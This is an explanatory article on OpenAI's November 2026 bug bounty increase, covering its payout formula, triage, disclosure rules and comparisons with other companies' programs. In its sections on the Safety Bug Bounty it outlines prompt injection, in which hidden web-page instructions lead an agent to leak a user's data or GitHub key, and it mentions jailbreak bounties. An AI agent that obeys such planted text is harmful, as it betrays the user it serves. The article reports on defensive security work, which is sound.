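# OpenAI's November 2026 bug bounty increase and its argument from AI-enabled attacks

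## Bug bounties and OpenAI's program before November 2026

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards for outside researchers who report security flaws in its products. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoint of the reward range for findings of medium severity and above more than quadrupled on average, and that new bonuses raised the largest possible payment to about $172,000. OpenAI tied the increase to attacks carried out with AI.

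The flaws in question are vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or a service that let someone do what they are not authorized to do, such as reading another customer's files or running commands on a company's server. A misplaced button is a bug but not a vulnerability. In its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) counts only flaws that "could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of its systems, software or data, meaning that an attacker could read them, alter them or make them unavailable.

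A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers who report vulnerabilities privately and follow set rules. Companies make such offers because their own staff miss some vulnerabilities. When it opened its program, OpenAI (2023) wrote that flaws can emerge in any complex technology and that it wanted outsiders' help in finding them. The money gives researchers a reason to look for flaws and to report them to the company rather than publish them, sell them or keep quiet.

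The company also pays only for results. OpenAI runs its program on Bugcrowd, a platform that handles reports and payments for many companies. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a researcher qualifies for a reward by being the first to report a previously unknown issue, and only if the report leads to a change in code or configuration. A researcher who finds nothing, or who finds a serious flaw after someone else has reported it, earns nothing, so most of the risk of a fruitless search falls on the researcher.

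### One report, from discovery to payment

Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reported it by the usual route. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task on its own.) Codex did not properly check certain text it received from GitHub, the site where many developers store their code. An attacker could use this to steal the digital key that gave Codex access to a user's GitHub account. According to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*, BeyondTrust built a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the vulnerability and its effect, and sent its report to OpenAI through Bugcrowd in December 2025.

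After researchers submit reports, the reports go through triage, in which they are checked, de-duplicated and ranked. Bugcrowd's *Managed Triage Guide* (2023) describes how the company does this. Its engineers, many of them current or former bug hunters, confirm that the report concerns a system the program covers and describes a real security problem. They check whether anyone has reported it before. Then they reproduce the flaw by repeating the researcher's steps, and ask the researcher for anything that is missing. Bugcrowd aims to take a first look at the most severe reports within one business day and finish triage within two. For all other reports, the targets are three days and seven days.

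Triage also assigns each finding a severity tier, which sets the range for its reward. Bugcrowd ranks findings from P1, the most serious, to P5, and its public catalogue gives each common type of flaw a starting rank, though Bugcrowd warns that the final rank may differ. The same coding mistake can expose one test account or a million real ones, so a researcher who demonstrates the damage has a better case than one who only names the mistake. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could adjust a reward for likelihood or impact and had to give the researcher a detailed explanation if it downgraded a finding, according to the blogger Programmer DD's summary in *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*.

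Bugcrowd sends each validated report to the company, which accepts it, approves the payment and fixes the bug. If the company has not acted on the report after two weeks, Bugcrowd starts following up. Bugcrowd says 90% of programs accept and reward reports within that time. A full fix can take longer, so the researcher may be paid before it is finished. Once the bug is fixed, the company can ask Bugcrowd's engineers to test the fix.

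The Codex case ran in a different order, with the first fix coming before the severity rating. According to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*, BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025. OpenAI issued a first fix on 23 December and stronger protections by 30 January 2026, then labelled the issue "Critical Priority 1" on 5 February, 51 days after the report. Stolen keys are clearly urgent even without a final rating, so OpenAI had good reason to patch first. But a researcher may then wait weeks to learn the tier, and therefore the size of the reward. BeyondTrust published its findings only after the fixes were in place, and ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, relayed them on 1 April in *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026).

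### Legal protection and its price

A researcher probing a company's systems looks much like an attacker to the company, and probing without permission is a crime in many countries. A bounty program gives researchers that permission. OpenAI's 2023 rules authorized testing within the program's scope and offered safe harbor, a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reports that researchers lose this protection if they use threats or extortion. They must also avoid disrupting systems or destroying data. In Programmer DD's summary, anyone who comes across other people's data must stop testing, report it and delete every copy. Bugcrowd's general terms ban some methods, including phishing and entering an office through an open door. Researchers who break the rules can lose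 their rewards on every Bugcrowd program, including future ones.

In 2023 OpenAI also required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until its security team authorized its release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of the report. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, called this "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. She argued that the best researchers will not give up their right to speak for pay that isn't guaranteed, and that the public should hear about flaws a company decides not to fix.

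OpenAI has since moved some way toward that view. Its November 2025 policy describes coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only once the owner has had time to fix it. OpenAI asks for confidentiality while it works on a repair, then agrees a publication date with the researcher, as happened with BeyondTrust's report. But OpenAI commits to agreeing a date only after a fix or a sufficient mitigation, so the policy does little for the flaws that most worried Moussouris, those that never get either. Bugcrowd's terms do not help with these flaws, because a program's disclosure rules cover rejected reports as well as accepted ones, and Bugcrowd treats nondisclosure as the default where a program states no rule. A researcher who wants to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw has to report it directly to the company, outside the bounty.

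Another reason outsiders see little of what the program finds is that OpenAI generally does not assign CVE numbers, the identifiers in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to flaws on its own servers, where much of ChatGPT runs. It generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes for others to run. A serious server flaw can therefore appear and be fixed without being listed in the catalogue.

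### The launch and the first increase

OpenAI opened the program on 11 April 2023, less than five months after releasing ChatGPT. Rewards ran from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries", the only findings that could earn more than $6,500. GBHackers listed the ordinary ranges as $200 to $500 for a P4 finding, $500 to $1,000 for a P3, $1,000 to $2,000 for a P2 and $2,000 to $6,500 for a P1, the most serious. Researchers had found 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*.

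The first large increase came on 26 March 2025, when OpenAI raised the maximum for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" from $20,000 to $100,000 and introduced temporary bonuses for flaws in chosen categories (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). The company wanted to "better address evolving threats" because it expected its adversaries to become "more tenacious, numerous and persistent" as it came closer to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). The only specific attack it mentioned was a recent spear-phishing campaign against its own employees, in which attackers sent deceptive messages tailored to particular people. OpenAI was therefore already arguing that better AI calls for bigger bounties a year and a half before November 2026, though with less support for the argument.

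A fivefold rise in the maximum may not mean much for the typical researcher. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that in spring 2026 the program's Bugcrowd page showed 417 rewarded findings and an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months. The advertised maximum was about 170 times that average, which would have been near the bottom of the P3 range in 2023. We can't tell from the average whether OpenAI was paying little for serious flaws or mostly receiving minor ones. The 2025 announcement raised the maximum for the rarest class of finding. In November 2026, OpenAI kept that $100,000 base and raised the ranges below it.

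### The Safety Bug Bounty

For its first three years, the program mostly excluded the behavior of the AI models themselves. OpenAI wrote on its Bugcrowd page in 2023 that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can add a missing permission check to the code, but a model's tendency to explain something dangerous comes from its training, and changing it may take a research project. OpenAI asked people to report such problems through a separate form and offered no reward for them.

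On 25 March 2026 OpenAI gave up part of that position by announcing a second, public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks of abuse and harm that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Much of its scope concerns agents, which can do damage that a chatbot that only converses cannot, because they can act on a user's behalf. The program also takes reports of models revealing proprietary information related to their reasoning, and of ways to bypass OpenAI's account bans and its controls on automated use.

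The Codex flaw belongs to the security program. It gave an attacker unauthorized access to an account, and engineers could fix it by changing code. OpenAI also directs any report of users reaching features or data beyond their permissions to that program.

In a typical case for the safety program, by contrast, a user asks ChatGPT's agent to read a web page that contains an attacker's instructions to send the user's private information elsewhere. If the agent complies, the attacker's text has taken control of it, which is called prompt injection. No access control has failed in the ordinary sense, because the user had allowed the agent both to read the page and to handle the information. OpenAI accepts such a report if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Such a threshold would be odd for most conventional flaws, but a model can respond differently to the same input, so a single success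 may be a fluke.

Neither program pays for ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own content rules. OpenAI's examples are a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language and one that draws out information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they give a direct path to user harm and the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This requirement addresses the 2023 objection by limiting rewards for problems with a model's behavior to those where somebody can say what to fix.

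The two programs overlap, and OpenAI's safety and security teams can move a report from one to the other, which may affect the researcher's reward. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety program pays up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, for severe and consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations for a fix. The security program's maximum at the time was $100,000, but only for exceptional findings, which are rare. Its ordinary P1 range stopped at $6,500 in 2023, slightly below the safety maximum. Still, a prompt injection that empties someone's mailbox could do as much harm as a stolen key, and there was no $100,000 reward for it. In the safety program's first few days, OpenAI rewarded two findings, at an average of $500, by Quinn's count.

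OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks, through occasional private campaigns that focus on particular kinds of harm. Researchers must apply to take part. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The first team to do this with several prompts would receive $10,000.

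## How a payment is calculated under the new rules

To calculate a payment from its security program, OpenAI first sets a base bounty according to the vulnerability's severity and the product that contains it. It then multiplies the base by up to three bonuses, for flaws covered by a current campaign, well-made reports and researchers with a record in the program. Together, the bonuses add at most about 72%, so the payment still depends mostly on the severity tier.

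### The base bounty

The table compares the new amounts reported by Pogorelec with the 2023 ranges in GBHackers' *OpenAI Launched Bug Bounty Program*.

| Severity tier | Range in 2023 | Midpoint in 2023 | From 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (P4) | $200–$500 | $350 | Left out of the announced average |
| Medium (P3) | $500–$1,000 | $750 | Raised |
| High (P2) | $1,000–$2,000 | $1,500 | Raised |
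| Critical (P1) | $2,000–$6,500 | $4,250 | Up to $30,000 in core products |
| Exceptional critical | Up to $20,000 | – | Up to $100,000, as since March 2025 |

For medium and high findings, Pogorelec reports no dollar amounts, only the more than fourfold average rise in midpoints.

The 2023 ranges may not be exactly the ones that OpenAI replaced, because it could have adjusted them in the 19 months after March 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000* still gave $200 to $6,500 as the normal range that month, and the size of the November increase suggests that OpenAI had not moved the ranges far since then. An increase from $6,500 to $30,000 would multiply the top of the critical range by 4.6, which is about what one would expect if midpoints more than quadrupled.

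The payment depends on the product as well as the severity of the flaw. The $30,000 maximum applies to what OpenAI counts as its core products, such as ChatGPT, Codex and the API Platform, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. A critical flaw in a less important system presumably earns less, since otherwise OpenAI would have no reason to single out the core products. OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2023, when each category of target had its own reward tiers and not every category could earn the full $20,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

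The increase also narrowed a gap that OpenAI had opened in 2025 by raising only the maximum for exceptional findings. Under the old range, a ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI judged critical but not quite exceptional could earn a base bounty of at most $6,500, while an exceptional one could earn up to $100,000, about 15 times as much. In core products, the exceptional maximum is now 3.3 times the critical maximum. The payment still depends heavily on whether OpenAI judges a finding to be exceptional, but less than it did before.

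### What a fourfold average means for one report

Although rewards have reportedly quadrupled, some researchers will get more than four times as much money for the same work, and others will get much less than that.

One reason is that the tiers may have risen by different factors. Suppose OpenAI tripled the medium midpoint to $2,250 and multiplied the high and critical midpoints by five, to $7,500 and $21,250. The average increase would be 4.3-fold, so OpenAI could truthfully say that midpoints had more than quadrupled on average, even though someone who mostly finds medium flaws would see rewards only triple. These midpoints are hypothetical, but the critical tier's actual range in core products ends at $30,000, so its midpoint must be at least $15,000, even if the range starts at zero. That is about 3.5 times the 2023 midpoint. For the midpoint to have at least quadrupled, the range would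 have to start at $4,000 or more.

OpenAI may also pay an amount other than the midpoint of a range. Suppose the range for the invented high tier rose from $1,000–$2,000 to $5,000–$10,000. A flaw that earned the old maximum of $2,000 would earn 2.5 times as much at the new minimum, while one that earned the old minimum of $1,000 would earn ten times as much at the new maximum. If OpenAI placed each flaw at the same relative point in both ranges, both would earn five times as much. A researcher cannot work out from the announced average which of these will happen, because it describes only the ranges and not where OpenAI places a report within them.

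Wider spacing between the tiers also makes the payment depend more on the severity rating. In 2023 the ranges met end to end, so a finding at the border between high and critical earned about $2,000 under either rating. For a flaw halfway up its range, the choice between high and critical changed the payment by $2,750, the difference between the two midpoints. With the invented midpoints above, that choice would change the payment by $13,750. Researchers therefore have more reason than before to contest a downgrade and to show what an attacker could do with the flaw.

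### The formula

Once OpenAI has set the base bounty, the rest is multiplication:

**payment = base bounty × campaign × quality × loyalty**

Each of the last three terms is a multiplier that equals 1 when the researcher does not qualify for that bonus. *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, an article from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, describes the case that produces the largest payment. A researcher finds an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT, such as one that lets an attacker read users' messages, and OpenAI sets the base at the full $100,000. The flaw is in a recent feature, which multiplies the payment by 1.30, to $130,000. The researcher's report is of high quality, which multiplies it by 1.15, to $149,500. The researcher also belongs to the highest loyalty tier, which brings the total to $171,925.

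The loyalty multiplier is almost certainly 1.15. Punto Informatico does not state it, but dividing the $171,925 total by $149,500 gives exactly 1.15. If OpenAI instead added the loyalty bonus at the end as a percentage of the base, the bonus would be $22,425, or 22.425% of $100,000, which is an unlikely rate to choose.

Multiplying the bonuses produces a larger payment than adding them. Adding bonuses of 30%, 15% and 15% would make the largest payment $160,000, but multiplying them makes it $171,925. The extra $11,925 arises because each bonus applies to an amount that the earlier ones have already increased. The quality bonus is 15% of $130,000 rather than of $100,000, and the loyalty bonus is 15% of $149,500. The order of the bonuses does not affect the total.

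The next table applies the same multipliers to three base bounties. The $1,000 column is easy to scale to any other amount.

| Bonuses that apply | Combined multiplier | $1,000 base | $30,000 base | $100,000 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $1,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Quality | 1.15 | $1,150 | $34,500 | $115,000 |
| Quality, top loyalty tier | 1.3225 | $1,322.50 | $39,675 | $132,250 |
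| Quality, campaign | 1.495 | $1,495 | $44,850 | $149,500 |
| All three | 1.71925 | $1,719.25 | $51,577.50 | $171,925 |

A newcomer who reports an exceptional flaw in a new feature, and reports it well, can therefore earn $149,500. That is $22,425, or 13%, less than the largest possible payment, which requires a history with the program. A critical flaw in a core product can earn $51,577.50 with every bonus, about half of what an exceptional finding can earn with none. A researcher with a serious finding thus gains far more by showing that it is exceptional than by collecting bonuses in a lower class.

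### What earns each bonus

The quality bonus rewards reports that save OpenAI's engineers work. OpenAI mainly asks for a proof of concept that works reliably. According to Pogorelec, it wants one because such a demonstration isolates the bug, shows under what conditions an attacker can exploit it and establishes how much harm would follow. An engineer who has all this can start on a fix without first having to reconstruct the attack from a description.

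In money, the bonus does little for small findings. On a $500 base it comes to $75, which will not pay for many extra hours of work on a demonstration. On a $30,000 base it is $4,500. But a good proof of concept can pay twice, because evidence of harm also affects the severity tier. If a demonstration persuades OpenAI to rate a flaw critical instead of high, the larger base will probably be worth much more than the 15%. (The bonus may also help OpenAI deal with careless or automated reports, a separate problem.)

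The campaign bonus directs researchers to whatever OpenAI most wants them to examine at the time. Under the new rules, short campaigns will reward people who test newly launched features. The case for paying extra for this is fairly strong, because fewer outsiders have looked at new code and more of its flaws are likely to remain. Attackers have also had little time to use a flaw that a researcher reports in the first weeks.

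The temporary bonuses OpenAI introduced in March 2025 applied to a type of flaw instead of a new feature. Until 30 April that year, OpenAI doubled the normal reward range to between $400 and $13,000 for access-control flaws rated P1 to P3, Neowin reported. These flaws let somebody reach data or functions meant for another person. The multiplier of 2 was larger than the 1.30 in the November example, but it applied to a much smaller base. It could raise a critical reward from $6,500 to $13,000, an extra $6,500, while a campaign at 1.30 can now raise a $30,000 reward to $39,000, an extra $9,000.

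The $171,925 maximum depends on the terms of a particular campaign. If OpenAI doubled rewards for exceptional findings and kept the other bonuses as they are, the same formula would give $264,500, unless OpenAI capped the total. With no campaign running, the largest payment falls to $132,250. Bonus money may also be limited, since Pogorelec writes that each campaign will have a dedicated bonus pool. If a pool is a fixed sum, a few large bonuses early in a campaign could use up much of it.

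The loyalty bonus depends on who reports the flaw. According to Punto Informatico, it favors researchers who have taken part in the program for longer. OpenAI created five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. The top tier, named "31337 (eleet)" after a hacker spelling of "elite", has the 1.15 multiplier, so the multipliers for the other four must be between 1 and 1.15.

Two people who report equally serious flaws in equally good reports can now receive different amounts. The bonus may still be worth the money to OpenAI. A researcher who has spent months learning how Codex handles permissions will probably find the next flaw in it faster than a stranger would, and the bonus gives that researcher a reason not to take those skills to another company's program. It offers nothing to a specialist who is deciding whether to look at OpenAI's products for the first time, so only the higher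 base bounties matter to that person.

### Reports made before the increase

OpenAI automatically applies the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet rewarded when it announced the change on 2 November. For bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement, starting on 3 October, it pays the difference if the finding would have earned more under the new ranges.

Pogorelec reports that the comparison includes base and loyalty awards, so it appears to leave out the quality and campaign bonuses. Suppose OpenAI paid $4,000 on 20 October for a critical flaw in ChatGPT that would now have a base award of $18,000, and the researcher qualifies for the top loyalty tier. The new award would be $18,000 × 1.15, or $20,700, so the researcher would receive a further $16,700. If the quality bonus also counted, the new award would be $23,805.

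Back payment affects when researchers report flaws before the next increase. A researcher who expects rewards to rise, and expects nothing extra for earlier reports, has a reason to hold back a serious flaw for a few weeks, leaving it unfixed. Researchers who know that OpenAI has paid the difference once have less reason to wait, at least when an increase seems close.

The cutoff produces some odd results because it depends on when OpenAI awarded the bounty, not when the researcher reported the flaw. Two researchers who each reported a critical flaw on 1 September could be paid at different rates. If OpenAI rewarded the first on 20 September, that researcher received the old rate and gets no back payment. If the second report was still pending on 2 November, it earns the new rate, possibly many thousands of dollars more. A cutoff based on the report date would also disadvantage some researchers,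 but it would have treated these two alike.

### What OpenAI has actually paid

The largest possible payment is about 291 times the three-month average of $590.95 that Quinn reported in spring 2026. Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025. Quinn's count a year later was 417, so the program had rewarded 208 findings in about a year, or 52 in a typical three months. At an average of $590.95, 52 findings cost about $31,000, well below the largest possible payment for one finding.

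OpenAI therefore almost certainly paid nobody $100,000 in those three months. One such payment would fit the average only if OpenAI had rewarded at least 170 findings, more than three times the usual number, and had paid almost nothing for the rest. The advertised maximum had been in place for a year by then, and OpenAI may have paid it in an earlier quarter.

By the same arithmetic, the program appears to have been a small expense. If the spring average had held all year, 208 findings would have cost about $123,000, less than one payment at the new maximum. Under the new rules, one critical finding at the top of the core range would cost almost as much as all the findings in a typical three months under the old rules.

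Averages can be misleading when they cover few payments. In the first days of the program, in April 2023, OpenAI's payments averaged $1,287.50, more than twice the later average of $590.95. Pringle reported that most of the early payments were between $200 and $300, but one was for $6,500. One payment of $6,500 and five averaging $245 would produce the early average. The fall in the average is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI became less generous or that the flaws became less serious. Small payments were common in both periods.

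That pattern also limits how far the average payment will rise. Consider an invented set of 100 findings: 75 low ones paid at $300 each, and 15 medium, 7 high and 3 critical ones, each paid at the midpoint of its 2023 range. The average is $570, close to the real average. If OpenAI quadruples payments for the 25 more serious findings and leaves payments for the low ones unchanged, the average rises to $1,605, 2.8 times the old figure. It would rise further only if OpenAI also raised the low tier, paid more bonuses or received a larger share of serious reports.

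Under the old rules, OpenAI paid researchers at Parameter Labs $5,000 for finding a vulnerability involving shared ChatGPT links that made it possible to read private chats. Punto Informatico cites this as an example of OpenAI's low earlier rewards. The amount is two-thirds of the way up the 2023 range for critical findings, so OpenAI probably rated the flaw critical but not exceptional. At the same point in the new range for core products, the base bounty would be at least $20,000, whatever the range's minimum. The quality bonus could bring that to $23,000.

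Yet Punto Informatico also gives the ability to read users' messages as an example of a flaw that could earn the full $100,000. OpenAI may classify such flaws by how many chats an attacker could reach. A flaw that works only through links users have shared exposes fewer people than one that opens any account's history. If OpenAI does classify them this way, the new rules would still put Parameter Labs' finding in the lower class, where it could earn at most $51,577.50, even with every bonus.

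## How the rewards compare with other large programs

OpenAI now offers more for a single serious flaw than Google does for one in its Chrome browser. It offers less than Apple for access to users' private data in an online AI service. OpenAI's largest payments are also well below the largest at Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta, but the highest rewards at Apple and Google are for taking over a phone, which is very different from breaking into ChatGPT.

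### The advertised rates

The table shows what each company offered in late 2026, except for the Microsoft and Meta figures, which date from about October 2025. The figures for those two companies come from a short roundup by the website 3DTested and are less certain than the rest.

| Program | One serious flaw | Maximum base | Maximum with bonuses | Main targets | Payments so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
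| OpenAI | Up to $30,000 | $100,000 | $171,925 | ChatGPT, Codex, API Platform | 417 findings by spring 2026 |
| Apple | Depends on what the attack achieves | $2,000,000 | Over $5,000,000 | iPhones, Macs, Apple's cloud services | Over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, 2020 to October 2025 |
| Google: Chrome | Up to $20,000 | $250,000 | About $500,000 | Chrome browser | Part of Google's total of $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025 |
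| Google: Android and devices | – | $1,500,000 | – | Pixel phones, Android | Over $2.9 million in 2025 |
| Microsoft | – | $250,000 | – | Windows, cloud services, other software | – |
| Meta | – | $300,000 | – | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | $25 million since 2011 |

Apple's $2 million reward is for an attack that starts with only a phone number or email address and takes control of the device's kernel, the core of its operating system, without the owner touching anything. Google's $1.5 million reward is for a similar attack that also defeats a Pixel phone's security chip and survives a restart. If the attack does not survive a restart, the maximum is $750,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*.

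Apple adds its bonuses together, while OpenAI multiplies them. Apple pays an extra 50% for flaws in new features of test versions and an extra 100% for flaws that get around Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that protects people who may be targets of spyware. A flaw that qualifies for both earns an extra 150%, which raises a $2 million reward to $5 million, and Apple may add more for exceptional research. OpenAI's three bonuses together add at most 72%.

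Google offers a bonus of up to $250,128 for exploiting memory in Chrome that its MiraclePtr defense should protect, TechRadar reports. MiraclePtr guards against use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. A researcher who broke MiraclePtr as part of a complete attack on the browser could in principle earn just over $500,000.

Researchers choosing a program also care about how predictable the payment is, and many would probably prefer a certain $80,000 to an offer of "up to $100,000". Apple has built Target Flags into its operating systems. Capturing one proves that a researcher has gained a particular level of control over the device, and each level corresponds to a reward. Apple says it confirms the amount as soon as it has validated the flag and pays in the next payment cycle, even if the flaw is still unfixed. OpenAI's researchers depend more on the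 company's judgment, because rating a finding exceptional instead of critical can add $70,000 to the reward. They may also wait weeks for a rating, as BeyondTrust did.

### Google cut its Chrome rates before OpenAI raised its own

Google and OpenAI both announced fourfold increases in the autumn of 2026, but Google's partly reversed a cut it had made to Chrome rewards in May. On 13 October, Google quadrupled its base reward for memory corruption flaws to $2,000 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). These flaws let an attacker alter the contents of a program's memory. The previous base was therefore $500. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, rightly calls the reversal partial, because the new rates are still far below those in a March 2025 copy of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*.

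| Chrome flaw | March 2025 | From 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, basic report | Up to $7,000, $10,000 or $25,000, depending on the part of the browser | $2,000 |
| Controlled write in the main browser process | Up to $90,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| Controlled write in the graphics or network process | Up to $70,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| Controlled write in the renderer | Up to $50,000 | Up to $8,000 |
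| Complete attack that escapes the browser's defenses | Up to $250,000 | Up to $250,000 |

In a controlled write, the attacker chooses what to put into the program's memory and where, which is often the last step before running their own code. A flaw in the renderer, the part of Chrome that displays web pages, earns a smaller reward because Chrome keeps the renderer in a sandbox that limits what it can do to the rest of the computer.

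One award shows how large the cuts are. In its August 2026 release notes for Chrome 152, Google (2026) lists $25,000 for a critical use-after-free flaw in ANGLE, a graphics component, which a researcher had reported on 27 March, before the cuts. Under the October rates, a report that demonstrated only a crash in the graphics process would earn $4,000, and even one that demonstrated a controlled write would earn at most $20,000.

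Google added some rewards in October. It now pays $2,000 for medium-severity flaws that do not involve memory and up to $20,000 for high-impact ones. It has also brought back a $2,000 bonus for researchers who build new fuzzers, tools that feed a program malformed input to make it fail. Reports submitted after 30 April and still under evaluation get the new rates. OpenAI's back payment is more generous in one respect, since it also covers some rewards the company had already paid.

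Google did not change its top rewards, and it does pay rewards that large. Cubbins (2026) reports in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* that Google paid the security company XBOW a record $250,000 for a complete Chrome attack, which XBOW's researchers built in six days with the help of an OpenAI model. That is $78,075 more than OpenAI would pay for any flaw in its own products, even with every bonus.

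### Why taking over a phone costs more

Apple's maximum reward for an attack through its Safari browser rises with each defense the attacker defeats. All of these attacks begin when someone opens a malicious web page. Running code inside the process that displays the page earns up to $10,000. Breaking out of that process's sandbox and gaining privileged control elsewhere on the device raises the maximum to $300,000, and reaching the kernel raises it to $1 million.

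The first step is worth only 1% of the whole because it achieves little by itself. To go further, the researcher needs an exploit chain, a series of flaws that each work reliably with the ones before. If Apple fixes any one of them while the researcher is still working, the chain may break. Apple also pays for single links, but much less. It pays $1 million for a network attack that reaches the kernel, or $2 million if the victim does not have to click on anything.

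Device flaws also stay useful to attackers for longer. When OpenAI fixes a flaw on its servers, the fix protects every user at once. A company that makes phones or browsers has to get its fix onto each user's device, and some people take weeks to install it. Google wrote in its notes for Chrome 152 that the update will roll out over days or weeks, and that it may restrict access to the details of the flaws until most users have the update. Someone who buys a phone exploit can keep using it against people who have not updated, while a buyer with a way into ChatGPT's servers could lose it as soon as OpenAI fixes the flaw. OpenAI may also notice the intrusion in its own records.

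Phone exploits also have rich buyers. Apple says the only system-level attacks on iPhones that it sees in real use come from mercenary spyware, which companies sell mainly to governments. It says these exploit chains cost millions of dollars to develop and that buyers use them against very few people. A bounty has to be large enough to make months of work worthwhile, but it can be less than such a buyer would pay, since many researchers would refuse to sell to one. Apple's defenses also push the price up by making each chain harder to build.

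A server flaw can still do as much harm as a phone exploit, or more. An attacker usually has to aim a phone exploit at one person at a time, while a flaw in a central service may expose millions of accounts at once. Apple seems to take this into account: it offers $1 million for broad unauthorized access to iCloud, its online storage service, even though it can fix iCloud centrally. But nobody had demonstrated such an attack when Apple announced the offer in October 2025, and Apple pays nothing unless someone claims the reward. OpenAI could make a similar offer for access to every ChatGPT account. The ease of fixing servers does not explain why OpenAI's maximum is $100,000, a tenth of Apple's for iCloud.

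### Reading another user's private data

A fairer comparison is between rewards for the same harm, such as an attacker reading someone else's private data. Apple's closest equivalent to ChatGPT is Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Like ChatGPT, it receives requests that may be very personal, and Apple can fix it without waiting for users to install anything.

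| Program | What the attacker does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Remotely obtains a user's requests from Private Cloud Compute | $250,000 |
| Apple | Does the same from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Apple | Uses a malicious iPhone app to obtain sensitive data | Up to $100,000 |
| Apple | Finds data that Private Cloud Compute exposes through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |
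| OpenAI | Reads users' ChatGPT messages, if OpenAI rates the flaw exceptional | Up to $100,000, or $171,925 with bonuses |
| OpenAI | Reads users' ChatGPT messages, if OpenAI rates the flaw critical | Up to $30,000, or $51,577.50 with bonuses |
| Google | Obtains a user's information through a high-impact Chrome flaw | Probably up to $20,000 |

Apple's reward for a remote attack is 2.5 times OpenAI's maximum base reward and about 1.5 times OpenAI's maximum with bonuses. Apple may pay more partly because its system is harder to attack. It designed Private Cloud Compute so that even its own staff cannot read users' requests, and a researcher has to defeat that design. OpenAI makes no equivalent promise for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and ChatGPT's many features, such as shared links and connections to other services, give a researcher more places to look for flaws.

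Apple's and OpenAI's rewards are closer for simpler mistakes. Apple pays $50,000 when Private Cloud Compute leaks data by accident, while OpenAI pays $30,000 for a critical flaw and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. The Parameter Labs finding about shared ChatGPT links might count as an accidental leak. OpenAI paid $5,000 for it, a tenth of Apple's amount, and could now pay $20,000 or more, which is at least 40%.

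The Google figure is less exact. In March 2025, Google offered up to $25,000 for a well-documented, high-impact Chrome flaw that disclosed user information. Since October 2026 it has offered up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws generally, which would presumably include a serious leak of this kind. A Chrome flaw also differs from a ChatGPT flaw in its reach, because the attacker normally has to get each victim to open a malicious page. Google's separate program for flaws in its online services, such as Gmail, would be a closer match for ChatGPT.

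Apple's rewards for the same harm can also vary widely. A researcher can earn $500,000 for getting sensitive data out of a locked iPhone, but earns $1,000 for getting at protected photos on a Mac without capturing a Target Flag. In the Mac case, the attacker already has software running on the victim's computer, so the flaw adds less to what they could do.

### Prompt injection, agents and jailbreaks

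OpenAI handles many attacks on its AI models through a separate program, the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays less, with a maximum of $7,500. The program covers prompt injection and data leaks through agents. Quinn names Codex and the Atlas browser among the products in scope, and SecurityWeek reports that the program also covers agents carrying out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale.

The November increase applied to OpenAI's security program, while prompt injections fall under its safety program. Unless OpenAI has raised its safety rewards separately, its top reward for a prompt injection is now a quarter of what it pays for a critical security flaw in a core product.

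The difference can be hard to justify from the victim's point of view. A flaw like the one BeyondTrust found in Codex, which exposed users' GitHub keys, could now earn up to $30,000 from the security program. If an attacker got the agent to reveal the same key by hiding plain-language instructions in a web page, the report would probably go to the safety program and earn at most $7,500. OpenAI has a reason to be cautious, since prompt injections may be easier to find and much harder to fix permanently, but a researcher who knows both rates will look first for flaws in the code.

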